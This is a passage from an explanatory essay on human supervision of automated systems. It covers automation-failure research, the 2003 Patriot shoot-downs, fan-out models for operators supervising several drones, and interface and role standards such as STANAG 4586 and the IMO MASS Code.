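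The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure the software carried out. In one, automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance when the automation failed. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, who could choose not to use the software. The other study used licensed crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that the crews' situation awareness rose with automation and that their performance when it failed did not measurably change.

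The most important difference between the study of licensed crews and the laboratory experiments may be what failed. Wickens and colleagues, who include three members of Onnasch's team, point out that in the crew study a plant valve failed to close while the procedure software kept working. Software designed to help with faults should make them easier to handle, so to test the trade-off, the software would have to stop or give the crew a wrong instruction.

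The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher levels of automation, which fits the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings too little weight, but people can feel out of touch and still perform well.

Licensed operators also differ from the students in most of the laboratory experiments because they know their plant well and work in crews. This may protect them, though perhaps not permanently. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would lack. A simulator study lasting a few days can't detect a loss of skill from one generation to the next.

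Jamieson and Skraaning returned to the dispute in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers have defined "automation failure" too narrowly or too broadly to know which failures make a suitable test. In the cargo mission, it matters whether the drone or the software fails. If drone four loses power and the software correctly reports it, the control-room results suggest that more automation needn't hurt and could help. If the software shows drone four in the wrong place, the laboratory results are the better guide. A unit that rehearses only drone failures that the software reports correctly may overestimate its operators' ability to step in.

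### When worse failures are worth accepting

More automation can be the better choice even if it makes failures worse, because failures may be rare. Suppose a highly automated design scores 95 out of 100 when everything works and 30 when the automation fails, while a less automated design scores 85 and 70. If *p* is the proportion of cases with a failure, the average scores are:

- highly automated: 95(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 95 − 65*p*
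- less automated: 85(1 − *p*) + 70*p* = 85 − 15*p*

The two designs perform equally well when *p*, the probability of failure, is 0.2, so the highly automated design is better only if failures occur in fewer than one case in five. Few units would fly drones whose software failed that often, so on these figures the highly automated design would nearly always be better.

The calculation treats every point as equally important, though, and a point lost in a failure may matter far more than one lost in routine work. If it counts *w* times as much, the break-even failure rate becomes 10 ÷ (10 + 40*w*). The same two designs can then rank differently from phase to phase, as these invented figures show:

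| Phase | Chance of failure | Weight of a point lost in a failure | Break-even failure rate | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, with the crew nearby | 5% | 0.5 | 33% | Highly automated |
| Transit, clear radio conditions | 5% | 1 | 20% | Highly automated |
| Transit, heavy jamming | 30% | 1 | 20% | Less automated |
| Delivery | 10% | 5 | 5% | Less automated |
| Recovery, low battery | 5% | 2 | 11% | Highly automated |

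The transit rows differ only in the chance of failure, so one night of jamming could change which design is the better choice. For delivery, the less automated design is better mainly because nobody can recover a misplaced load.

A real comparison would need separate scores for each phase and wouldn't assume that both designs fail equally often. The failure score may also depend on the failure rate. If operators of very reliable software practise so little that their score at failure drops from 30 to 10, the break-even rate without weighting falls from one in five to one in seven. The highly automated design would still score higher on average if failures were rare enough, but each failure would be worse.

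### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The psychologist John Hawley, who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, later led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces them to choices made decades earlier.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where radar tracks were easier to misidentify, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to approve each step. The Army was impressed and reduced crews' experience and training, although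 operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley had warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

In the first accident, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile, and the battery shot the Tornado down.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared its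 expected target, it switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The two accidents killed three aircrew.

Boredom and panic don't really explain the second accident, although the commanding general who requested the assessment described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The tactical director was alert and responding to a reported threat, but either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do in automatic mode. Standby, the commanders' new precaution, gave them a chance to hold fire, but it helped cause this mode confusion by turning a preparatory order into an order to shoot.

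An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than at the time and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, lists the wider causes. Nobody had properly worked out which tasks automation left to the operators or whether they could do them. Their training consisted largely of drills and didn't include the warnings about misclassification. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, and a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system contributed too.

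American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that campaign, nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were mistakes. That is below the one-in-five threshold in the unweighted calculation, but using that threshold here would be misleading because it treats a downed friendly aircraft like any other lost point. The 18 per cent also covers only the targets Patriot engaged, so it doesn't measure how often Patriot misclassified aircraft overall.

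Hawley's explanation closely fits Bainbridge's argument, but two accidents can't establish how much each cause contributed. Hawley was also judging events that seemed to confirm Hawley's own warning from 11 years earlier. The safest conclusion is that a person who can in principle stop a weapon may not know which order will fire it.

### Displays and a vibrating vest

Better displays are a natural remedy for lost awareness and mode confusion. A presentation hosted by NASA lists transparency, meaning letting people see what the automation is doing, as a way to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. The 2014 analysis looked for evidence that good displays do this and found none, though its authors thought they had too few experiments to rule it out.

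*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a display that uses touch, run at Cranfield University in England. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. In each trial the vehicle travelled for about ten seconds, an alert sounded, and up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second. Participants pressed a key when they were ready and reported how many other vehicles there were, where they came from and in what order.

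They did this with screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. For the car, vibrations on the back showed the direction of each of eight possible hazards. The drone had 14 possible hazards at three heights, so vibrations on the chest or abdomen also indicated hazards above or below it. Each person completed three trials with each of the six combinations of vehicle and display, and rated their awareness and workload after each trial. The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts the rating of the situation's demands.

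| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness higher with the vest, whether or not they also had screens, and the vest did not detectably change their workload. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when monitoring the drone. But the drone had more possible hazards and a more complicated set of vibrations, so the results don't show that aircraft are inherently harder to monitor. The vest's benefit looked larger for the drone, but that difference was not statistically significant.

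The study measured how aware people felt, which can reflect confidence more than knowledge. Wang and colleagues had the participants' reports of each hazard but don't say how accurate those reports were. No participant took control of a vehicle, the trials were too short for attention to fade, and the alert announced every hazard.

More importantly, the vest always worked because the simulation had the position of each hazard and turned it into a vibration. That is probably why people felt more aware with the vest on and the screens off than with the screens alone. If a real drone's software missed a hazard, the vest would stay still and the operator might feel safe. A vest could be useful during a cargo landing, when the operator is watching one drone and another needs attention, but mainly if the software has detected the problem.

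Designers can at least make some software failures easier to see. Automation can hide a growing problem, as it did with the ice on the wing, so Bainbridge wanted automated systems to report unusual trends and to fail obviously rather than gradually. A drone that has to lean further into the wind to stay on course should alert the operator before it runs out of thrust. The display should also show what each available command will do in the current mode, which the tactical director needed to know.

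### Practice before and during the mission

Training can restore skill and teach people how the automation fails. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general problem-solving. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

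After the shoot-downs, the Army began to teach Patriot crews that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classifications, and the Army added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley reports that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision. In a good exercise for a drone unit, the software would show a believable but false position, and the operator would not be told beforehand that anything would go wrong.

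Regular manual work maintains both skill and awareness. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and the flight-simulation experiment supports this, since ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring. People can also keep one important part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did with full automation. This result supports keeping people involved in decisions, as Onnasch's team advised, but the experiment measured monitoring, not how well pilots took over after a failure.

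Practising on real missions puts deliveries at risk. If software misplaces two loads in a hundred and the operator misplaces ten, flying every fifth delivery by hand would raise the expected number of misplaced loads from 2 to 3.6 per hundred. A unit could avoid most of this increase by having operators practise over a training ground, or fly empty drones by hand on the way home. They would get less experience of landing under pressure, but their mistakes would not leave a platoon without water.

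### Fallback states

None of this helps if the operator has five seconds. A fallback state, a predefined safe condition that the machine enters by itself, can turn a five-second problem into a one-minute one. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't just switch off, so its designers have to find some other condition that is safe for long enough. For the cargo drones, that condition changes with the phase:

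| Phase | Fallback state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Stay on the ground, or land at once | Clear ground beside the crew |
| Transit | Hold position briefly, then fly home | Battery, and navigation that still works under jamming |
| Delivery, above 60 metres | Wait one minute for an answer, then fly home | Battery, and a safe place to hover |
| Delivery, below 20 metres | Keep the load and climb | Sensors that detect the problem |
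| Recovery | Land at the nearest reserve site | A site chosen before take-off |

The Defense Science Board complained that units made too little use of automatic return after a lost link, which suggests that the technology was not the main obstacle. But fallback states can also fail. A drone that has lost track of its position can't reliably fly home, and one that keeps hovering near the front may be shot down. If several drones enter a holding pattern together, the operator has to deal with all of them at once when their batteries run low.

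Below 20 metres, the operator in the example has neither video nor control, so training and displays can't enable them to step in. The drone won't enter its fallback state either if its sensors miss a wounded soldier. For failures too fast for a person to handle, Bainbridge's rule was to provide a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and not to build the system if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The unit can apply that rule by adding a second kind of sensor, having the platoon keep everyone out of a marked square, or not landing there.

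## How many machines one person can supervise

If a drone can safely wait a minute for an answer, its operator can spend that minute on another drone. Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise at once without loss of performance. Researchers estimate it by comparing how long each machine can run unattended with how much attention it then needs. The figure of five drones in the example mission comes from a Ukrainian unit's practice, not from such an estimate. On plausible figures, one person could just manage five drones in transit but far fewer at delivery.

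### The basic formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it reaches a tree or a rock. The user then points it in a new direction and can ignore it until it next stops. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, so someone must first decide what counts as acceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring the machine back to that standard, including working out what is wrong.

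Each machine alternates between the two, which gives the formula in two steps:

- share of the person's time that one machine takes = IT ÷ (NT + IT)
- fan-out = 1 ÷ that share = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

In the fan-out formula, NT ÷ IT + 1, the 1 is the machine the person is dealing with now, and NT ÷ IT (neglect time divided by interaction time) is how many others they can deal with before that machine needs attention again. A machine that someone steers continuously has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

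A designer can raise fan-out without improving performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A cargo drone flying at half speed would need fewer decisions per minute but would deliver the water late. Neglect time also depends on the operator, since people who don't trust a robot step in sooner. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) attributes overoptimistic estimates of fan-out partly to this mixing of robot capability with human behaviour. If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds but a distrustful operator checks it every 60, and each check takes 30 seconds, fan-out falls from five to three.

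### Transit, delivery and staggered arrivals

Suppose a cargo drone in transit can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. Fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5, so one operator can handle five drones. At delivery, suppose the drone can hover unattended for only 20 seconds and then needs 120 seconds of attention. Fan-out is then 20 ÷ 120 + 1, or about 1.2, so the operator can handle one drone.

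When all the drones go through the mission together, the most demanding phase limits how many one operator can supervise. Each drone spends 50 minutes in transit and three delivering. Averaging over the whole trip gives a fan-out of about four, which is misleading because an operator with four drones over their landing places could still land only one of them.

Staggering the arrivals relaxes that limit, because only one drone at a time is in the demanding phase. Adding up the shares of the operator's time shows by how much:

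| Situation | Share of the operator's time needed |
|---|---|
| Five drones in transit | 5 × 20% = 100% |
| Five drones delivering at once | 5 × 85.7% = 429% |
| One delivering, four in transit | 85.7% + 4 × 20% = 166% |
| One delivering, four that software looks after in the meantime | 85.7% |

Staggering removes most of the excess, but not all. The other four drones would have to share the remaining 14 per cent of the operator's time, so each would have to fly unattended for 13.5 minutes between checks. Even then, the operator would be free for only 20 seconds at a time, which is too short for a 30-second check. On these figures, five drones are therefore possible only with the design in which software decides on recalls during a landing.

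If software can look after every drone in transit, the number one person can supervise depends on how often drones can land. With one landing every four minutes and a round trip of 53 minutes, about 13 drones could be in the air at once with only one landing at a time. Adding a fourteenth would not increase the number of landings per hour.

### Why machines have to wait

Five drones in transit take up all of the operator's time, and the operator can keep up only if each drone needs attention just as the previous one has been dealt with. In practice, these demands bunch together. If jamming hits all five at once, the operator attends to the first immediately, but the second waits 30 seconds and the fifth waits two minutes. At 15 metres a second, the fifth drone flies 1.8 kilometres while it waits.

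Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such waits to the formula. A machine may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but they count that as part of interaction time. With WT for the first two kinds of waiting, the formula becomes:

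- fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

When jamming hits all five drones, the average wait is 60 seconds, and fan-out drops to 120 ÷ 90 + 1, or 2.3. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. They cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Based on the transit figures, an operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time can supervise at most three drones, even if none of them ever waits.

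In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. They had to keep the drones on schedule, reroute them around new threats, and make sure each one armed and fired at the right target. Three people used each of four versions of a planning aid: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended changes, and a version in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

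Waits that occurred because nobody had noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds in the queue. Including the waits cut estimated fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version. The cut was 36 per cent even when the computer did the arming and firing.

The version with recommendations did worst. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain in their earlier report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, that people tried to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been fixing the next few minutes. The most automated version scored best on several measures, but its drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, which fan-out does not measure.

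Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events clearly limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. The experiment is small for such a general conclusion, with three people per version. Its measure of unawareness is also rough. The researchers counted a wait as lost awareness if a drone had a problem and the participant was doing nothing else, so someone who had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it may have counted as unaware. Whether the operator has noticed a fault matters for the cargo drones because an alarm can shorten the wait if the operator hasn't noticed, but it doesn't help a drone that is waiting in a queue.

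### Choosing which machine to deal with first

Operators can also lose time by attending to the wrong machine. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) gave 16 people teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The participants had eight minutes to fetch 22 objects from an unfamiliar building and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end.

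The score was highest with four to six robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six, while the number of robots lost kept rising with team size. People with eight robots could have left two outside and scored as well as they did with six, but only three of the 16 did anything like this. Most sent too many robots in and spent the last minute pulling them out without any objects. Poor planning therefore partly caused the decline beyond six. A drone unit could prevent this by agreeing before take-off to fly three drones on a night of heavy jamming.

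Crandall and colleagues then built a computer model of the task and searched for the best order for attending to eight robots. The model predicted that people who followed this order would score nearly three points more. The team tested this prediction with 12 new participants, who ran eight robots in three ways. They chose the next robot themselves, chose with the model's suggestions highlighted, or pressed a button and took whichever robot the software picked.

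Letting the software pick the robot did not produce the predicted gain. Scores were slightly lower, though the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and 12 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. People spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the software picked it, apparently because they had to work out what was happening there. They rated their workload lower in that arrangement, but eight of the 12 liked it least. Eight liked the highlighted suggestions best, although their choices matched the advice only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when they couldn't see it.

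A computer upgrade between the two studies also made the mouse wheel more sensitive. This cut the time people took to search a map from 20 seconds to 15 and improved performance so much that the original predictions no longer applied. Because such a small change to the controls can have this much effect, a unit should be wary of applying a fan-out measured on one control station to another.

Crandall and colleagues recommend using such models to guide attention rather than dictate it. For the cargo mission, that would mean highlighting the drone with the least battery to spare but letting the operator ignore it, since the operator might know that another drone is about to reach a platoon under fire.

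### Five, ten and fifteen drones over a miniature city

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested larger fleets with a new kind of display. A mixed-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the real room, shows the pilot a three-dimensional miniature of the city and its drones, beside a flat map and a status board. The pilot can zoom in on one drone and fly it by hand, redraw its route, or leave it to the software. The other drones carry on by themselves, and hold position or fly home if they run into serious trouble. An early version zoomed in and followed the selected drone automatically, but pilots lost their sense of the wider mission, so the team made the change of view gentler.

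Before the main study, the team estimated fan-out using Olsen and Wood's method from *Fan-out*, which divides the average interval between interactions by the length of an interaction. This is equivalent to the basic formula if the interval runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. A drone needed the pilot every 263 seconds for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound because real flights would have delays, poorer video and higher stakes. The estimate also assumes that the pilot is always busy. Applying the 70 per cent limit would reduce it to about seven.

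Six experienced pilots then inspected five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each time. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked what was happening:

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
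| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Whether 15 drones were too many depends on what counts as a loss of performance. Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives about 198, 382 and 482 points inspected, so the largest fleet still inspected the most points. Output per drone fell, but the pilots may not have been the cause. There were only 532 points to inspect, and 15 drones covered about 90 per cent of them, so some drones may have been running out of work. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and warn that it can make fan-out look lower than it is.

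Awareness of the drones' condition, however, fell mostly between five and ten drones. One pilot said "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. With five drones, pilots rerouted them to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and dealt with alarms. Relying on alarms may be acceptable for inspecting walls, where a missed photograph can be taken the next day, but a supervisor who does so could easily fail to notice a load heading for the wrong trench.

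Xu and colleagues treat five to ten drones per pilot as the practical range. This figure is rough because the study had six pilots and their scores varied widely. The study also didn't compare the miniature city with an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether the city raised the number of drones a pilot could supervise.

### Ratios outside the laboratory

The pilots of Lasar's Group, with up to five bombers each, come closest to the example mission because they carry out their strikes one after another, which staggers the arrivals. Euromaidan Press, citing the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, gives no figures for losses or missed targets. Five is therefore a reported maximum in combat use, and outsiders cannot tell from it how well the fifth bomber performs compared with the first.

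The same article describes navigation modules from the company Sine Engineering that let a small reconnaissance drone fly to its post, watch for 30 to 40 minutes and return while the pilot only turns the camera. The neglect time is long, but the article gives no figure for drones per operator beyond "several". An officer of another Ukrainian unit warns that automatic launch from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people. Fan-out measures only how many machines one supervisor handles, so a unit can double it and still need a larger crew.

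Such ratios are not typical. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current technology as one operator running several machines. It finds that swarms able to react collectively to new situations have had no meaningful use in Ukraine. According to a RUSI guest commentary, most cheap reusable drones still have one operator each, and even that is unusual outside Ukraine.

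The Ukrainian company Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones and had tested it with up to 25, but a typical mission used three, one to look for targets and two to drop bombs. The crew also numbered three: an operator who set the target zone and ordered strikes, a planner and a navigator. One person commanded all three drones, but the mission used as many people as it would have with one pilot per drone. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the communications network, a limit that measurements of the operator would not reveal.

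DARPA's four-year OFFSET programme attempted far larger numbers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a late trial of whether one operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. The team deployed the swarm by setting mission-level objectives, so the operator's task differed from that of a FleetScape pilot supervising 15 vehicles.

An operator who takes a minute to give one order that moves 30 vehicles spends two seconds of attention per vehicle. The basic formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a separate interaction with each machine. The time saving disappears if ten vehicles then develop different faults, since the operator has to diagnose them one by one. The number of vehicles under command is therefore a poor guide to the operator's workload, or to how many of them the operator could rescue.

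In civil aviation the numbers are much smaller. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation in which one ground supervisor oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes near San Francisco, with problems introduced in some sessions. The supervisor's main visible job was talking to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures to handle the flights among conventional traffic. The researchers measured response times, delays, awareness and workload, but the July 2026 article gives no results, so it doesn't show whether one person can safely supervise three aircraft. Radio calls also make the job harder than one might expect with only three aircraft, because a controller who calls two of them in quick succession expects both to answer, while a task like checking a battery can be put off.

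Remote assistants for driverless taxis, such as those at Waymo, have a narrower job. They provide guidance when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, and the car does the driving. If each car needed 30 seconds of help once an hour, the basic formula would give a fan-out of 121. But if a power cut put out the traffic lights and 40 cars requested help at once, the last one would wait nearly 20 minutes for a lone assistant, or 90 seconds if ten assistants shared the queue.

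A ratio of cars to assistants therefore describes how a company staffs a team, not how many cars one person could safely supervise alone. Drone units could use the same arrangement. Two operators sharing ten drones could each take whichever drone needed help next, which would shorten the queue when several faults occurred at once. But either operator might have to take over a drone they hadn't looked at since take-off.

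## What can be standardised: interfaces, roles and the record of who does what

Two operators who share ten drones can relieve each other only if either control station can command every drone. They also need to know who is controlling each drone at any moment and who is responsible for it. Standards can help by specifying the interface (the messages between control station and machine), the record of who does what, or the roles of the people involved. NATO has worked mainly on interfaces, the International Maritime Organization on the record, and the US Federal Aviation Administration on roles.

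### One control station for many kinds of drone

A manufacturer's control station often works only with that manufacturer's drones, so an army that buys from four companies may need four kinds of station and four training courses. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drone control systems, avoids this by splitting the control system into two parts. The core holds the operator's displays and planning tools. A vehicle-specific module translates between the core and one type of drone.

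When the operator marks a new waypoint, the core sends it as a standard message, and the module converts it into the format the drone's autopilot needs. Position and battery readings travel back the same way. If the unit buys a different drone, it needs a new module but can keep the station. Another interface connects the core to outside military networks, so headquarters can send taskings and receive pictures.

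The standard also defines five levels of interoperability, which set out how much another station can do with a drone:

| Level | What the station can do | Example with a cargo drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another system | Battalion staff see a picture that the operator forwards |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | Soldiers at the landing site watch its video |
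| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera | Those soldiers turn the camera towards the trees |
| 4 | Control the drone in flight, but not launch or recovery | A distant operator reroutes it |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery | The crew at the launch site runs the whole flight |

These levels describe what a station may command, not how automated the machine is. An operator could have level 4 control over a drone they steer by hand or over one that flies itself.

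Level 5 adds launch and recovery to the control allowed at level 4, so the line between them follows mission phases. Launch and recovery usually need people on the spot and a fast, direct radio link, while someone far away can control the drone in between. The US Air Force has long flown its larger drones this way, with one crew near the runway for take-off and landing and another flying the mission by satellite. This division suits an aircraft that takes off and lands once. But a cargo drone that unloads at the front has to land and take off again mid-mission, so a unit would have to decide whether a level 4 station can command that landing.

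STANAG 4586 doesn't cover how proficient the operator must be or how a force should use its drones. Two stations can therefore exchange every message correctly while their operators misunderstand each other. For example, one operator may expect a drone on hold to wait for its next command, but the unit that lent it has set it to return home after a minute.

A shared message format also does not give every station the same performance. Even the mouse wheel affected performance in Crandall's robot experiments, and no standard for messages between station and robot would cover that effect. An operator who can safely supervise three drones on one compliant station may manage only two on another.

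Interfaces are still worth standardising, because software engineers can check whether two systems exchange messages correctly. The main drawback is that the standard messages cover only the features that drones share. Manufacturers can add private messages for special features, but a control station that doesn't recognise those messages can't use the features. If one of them automatically detects people under the drone, the operator may not get the information needed to approve a landing.

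### Mixed fleets and orders in plain language

STANAG 4817 extends the common control system to several domains, so that one station could work with vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. This makes common commands harder to define. A ground robot told to stop can stand still for hours, but a boat drifts and a multirotor drone uses battery power to stay in place. The same "stop" message could therefore create a different problem with each vehicle, and the supervisor also has to know how long each can safely remain stopped.

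The Pentagon wants to standardise less of what the supervisor does and leave more to software. In January 2026 it opened a prize competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. A commander would state the aim and limits in ordinary language, and the software would turn them into instructions for each vehicle in a mixed fleet.

This would spare people from learning a separate set of menus for each vehicle, but ordinary language is less exact than a menu. If a commander asks for water to reach the eastern platoon first, the software might send that platoon's drone off first, even though a drone leaving later on a shorter route would arrive before it. An interface standard might not catch this error, because every message to the drones could still be valid. An orchestrator therefore needs both a standard interface to the machines and a way for the commander to check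 its interpretation, such as having it read back the expected arrival times.

### A ship's record of who does what

Shipping has gone furthest in standardising the record of who does what. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate. According to IMO (2026), the code is voluntary from 1 July 2026, and a binding version is expected by July 2030 and due to take effect in January 2032. Governments are to gather experience with the voluntary version in the meantime.

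IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) builds the record from a few definitions:

- an agent is a person or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions;
- a control action is acquiring information, analysing it, deciding or implementing an action, which are the four stages of cognition;
- a voyage phase is a part of the voyage marked by a recognisable change of surroundings, or by the start or end of an operation;
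- a mode of operation is the condition under which a function runs: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board.

Because each stage counts as a control action, a program that only analyses radar echoes is an agent, and so is the officer who uses the analysis to decide on a turn. The definition of a voyage phase is more flexible than the Defense Science Board's division into start, middle and end, letting a designer treat open sea, the approach to a port and mooring as separate phases.

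A record attached to the ship's safety certificate brings these terms together in a table. For each voyage phase, it lists the ship's functions and the modes in which each can run. Each row states who or what performs the function, who or what supervises it, and where each is located.

A separate document, the task allocation summary, describes how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It must be detailed enough for the government that registers the ship to judge the operators' expected workload and cognitive support. Under the code, the summary also helps determine how many people the ship needs and what extra training its crew should have. A company that reassigns a task from crew to software in the summary therefore has to consider who will be available to take over when the software fails.

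The code's table has one column for who performs a function and no separate entries for the four stages, a weakness that the code's definitions could have prevented. A company could write "software" beside collision avoidance whether the software decided on a turn or only carried out one that an officer chose. The summary is supposed to focus on control actions, so it may include the missing detail, but only if the government insists.

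### When a ship can no longer stay within its limits

The code also standardises the terms for what happens when something goes wrong. A ship's operational envelope describes what the ship can do and within what limits, including area, weather, traffic and radio coverage. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own limits, called its operational design domain.

Suppose fog blocks the view of a ship's cameras. The camera system is outside its domain, but if radar still lets the ship navigate safely, the ship remains within its envelope, in a "degraded state" under the code. If the radar then fails, the ship may be unable to stay within its envelope and have to enter a fallback state, perhaps by stopping or anchoring. If it then drifts towards rocks, its operators follow a contingency plan.

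IMO wants each fallback state defined beforehand, tested and assessed for risk. A ship may need more than one, since anchoring doesn't work in deep water. The ship also has to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. These requirements are more demanding than providing a "return home" button, because the designer has to show that the fallback doesn't itself create an intolerable risk.

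The envelope includes the division of tasks between people and systems. On a plain reading, a ship can therefore leave its envelope because a remote operator has walked away from the desk, even if the seas are calm and every machine is working. The same idea would help with the cargo drones. If the plan relies on the operator to diagnose faults and the operator is busy landing drone two, the operator's unavailability limits the mission just as a strong wind would.

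### Oversight, override and the master

Under the code, people should be able to interpret what the systems report, supervise them, check their decisions where appropriate and override them. The people managing a ship should also always be ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

Evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem makes it hard to believe that last requirement can always be met. Even alert operators can misunderstand what a machine is set to do, and no remote operator can take over once the link has failed. The code's own provisions for fallback states and lost connections imply that takeovers will sometimes be impossible.

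Two other provisions can conflict. People need "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume control, but the navigation override has to work immediately. On the open sea, a ship may have many minutes before it meets another, so a person can assess the situation before taking over. In a narrow harbour entrance, the override still gives them immediate control, but they may have to choose between acting late and acting before they understand the situation.

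The code's handover rules allow control from only one place at a time, and the current control location must be clearly visible both on the ship and ashore. A transfer must not leave the ship uncontrolled. These rules guard against conflicting orders and tasks left undone after a transfer.

Every ship also has one human master at a time, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. The master may work ashore only if nobody is on board. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, and each needs time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. Software may plan the voyage, but the master approves the plan.

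Some of the master's duties, such as helping people in distress, have little to do with navigation. A ship without a crew still needs a plan that lets its master do this, and anyone it picks up should have a way to talk to the people ashore. A list of functions based on the ship's ordinary work could easily omit this duty.

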